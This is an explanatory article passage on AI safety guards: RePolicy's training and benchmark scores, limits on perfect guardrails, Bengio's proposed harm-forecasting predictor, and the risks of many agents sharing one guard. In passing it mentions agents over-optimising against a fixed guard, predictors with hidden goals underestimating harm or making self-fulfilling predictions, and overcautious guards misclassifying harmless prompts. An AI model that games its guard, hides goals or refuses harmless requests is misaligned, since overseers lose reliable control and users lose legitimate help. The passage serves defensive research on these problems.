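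The training data consist of more than 20,000 synthetic records, each paired with a rule and a verdict. After learning from examples, the guard trained by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = 0.1\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{rule}} + 0.6\,R_{\text{verdict}}$$

where each term is 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. The researchers shuffled and renumbered the documents and added irrelevant ones, so that the guard couldn't just memorise that a certain number usually goes with a certain kind of case. During this training, the share of cases in which it selected the right document rose from about 94.4% to 98.5%.

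On 7,369 records from six benchmarks, RePolicy's average F1 was 88.2. The best of 19 other systems, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 84.2, and the best specialised guard, AgentDoG-4B, scored 79.7. But Claude didn't receive the rules RePolicy had, and newer models have since replaced it. DynaGuard-4B, which received the same rules, scored 76.5. One benchmark contains only unsafe records, so a guard that flags everything would get a perfect score on it. Without that benchmark, RePolicy still leads Claude by about 3.7 points.

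Most of the improvement came from the first stage of training, which raised the average from 58.5 to 87.0. A version that went through reinforcement learning without selecting rules reached 85.8, so selecting rules added only about 2.3 points. Because the benchmarks have fixed verdicts, they show that the guard can find a relevant rule and reach the expected verdict. They don't show that its verdict would change if a company changed the rule, which an organisation would rely on when reusing the guard.

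RePolicy is much better than ordinary guards at recognising harm that builds up over several steps. AgentHazard, the benchmark with only unsafe records, contains tasks in which each step may look acceptable on its own. RePolicy's F1 score implies that it caught about 98% of the records, while WildGuard caught about 8%. WildGuard also received the whole record, except the middle of very long ones, so a guard needs training on long records as well as access to them.

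But these were all records of finished work. In the password example, the guard gave its verdict after the email had already arrived. To prevent harm, a guard must judge unfinished work and decide when to interrupt, which Jiang and colleagues leave to future research. It must also have something safe to do next. ReGuard, for example, replaces the dangerous action. Jiang and colleagues add that the library must contain a suitable rule, and they advise against relying on RePolicy alone where the stakes are high.

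Even a clearly written rule can be impossible to enforce perfectly. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a guard can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the rule. For example, an algorithm can check whether a text contains a certain password, but none can determine for every possible program whether running it would eventually delete a file. The theorem doesn't show how often guards make mistakes in practice.

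### A guard that forecasts harm

An agent's next action may lead to harm later even if it breaks no written rule. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guard that estimates the probability of such harm and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The guard would use a Scientist AI, a system that would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals of its own. Where a safety rule is ambiguous, the system would estimate the probability that the action violates at least one of several plausible interpretations.

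One proposal is to start by fine-tuning an existing language model as a guard that estimates risks and gives brief explanations. The long-term goal is to train a new system from scratch, because a model trained to imitate people may also pick up human goals and a tendency to deceive. The proposal also requires the guard to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so that the AI can't easily get around it.

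Future harm depends on the agent's policy, so this guard would need information about the agent with each query, as V0 does. A sufficiently good predictor could then serve many agents, but its forecast for one would not automatically apply to another.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a more formal version of the proposal. Their guard blocks an output if

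$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(\text{harm}\mid \text{output}) - \mathrm{logit}\,P(\text{harm}\mid \text{no output}) > \alpha$$

If medical advice would raise a patient's risk from 1% to 2%, the difference is about 0.70. If the risk is 30% either way, the difference is zero and the guard allows the advice.

The predictor's training data would have to distinguish "someone wrote that X is true" from "X is true", so that it learns to explain claims instead of repeating them. The paper states what this labelling must achieve but doesn't provide a finished method. Training must also never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. Otherwise, the predictor could learn to influence events, for example by making self-fulfilling predictions.

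Under these and other assumptions, the paper proves that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous before training at any level of training error, and C is the factor by which training could increase that share. With illustrative values of one in a million for R and 100 for C, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. The researchers argue that both R and C should be small.

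The proof concerns predictors that underestimate harm in a coordinated way, as one with a hidden goal might. It doesn't cover deliberately misleading questions, interactions between several predictors, or errors caused by too little data or computing power. For a guard that many agents share, such errors could be just as serious as hidden goals.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that if the guard has to be as capable as the agent, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent. Bengio and colleagues (2025) answer that companies may build such agents anyway. In the 2026 design, ordinary program code that people can inspect supplies any goal-directed behaviour, so no separate untrusted agent is needed, which partly concedes the objection. A cheaper guard would make more economic sense, but the impossibility paper also cites theorems showing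 that a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful model.

### Errors that every agent shares

When many agents use the same guard, they share its blind spots. Suppose 1,000 agents encounter a new type of harmful request, and each guard has a 5% chance of missing that type. If each agent has its own independently developed guard, about 50 agents will be unprotected. If they all share one guard, there is a 95% chance that all of them are protected and a 5% chance that none are. The expected number of unprotected agents is the same, but sharing a guard makes it much more likely that all 1,000 are unprotected at once.

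A shared corrector can similarly give many models the same bias. If it tends to remove useful medical details, every assistant that uses it will become less useful to doctors. An over-cautious guard also makes every assistant that uses it less useful. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that WildGuard correctly classified only 77% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about killing a mosquito.

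A second guard helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first's. If each misses 5% of harmful answers independently, both miss only 0.25%, but if they miss the same answers, the second adds nothing. In the storytelling experiment, three of the four judges became worse in the same direction, so guards from different developers can still share weaknesses. Training agents to satisfy a fixed guard also makes errors more likely, because agents can over-optimise against it as they can against a fixed reward model.

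When agents share one checking model, a single repair to it can protect them all, but it can also introduce a new error everywhere. Operators can reduce this risk by trying each new version on a few agents first, and by reviewing a sample of the answers it approves as well as those it blocks.
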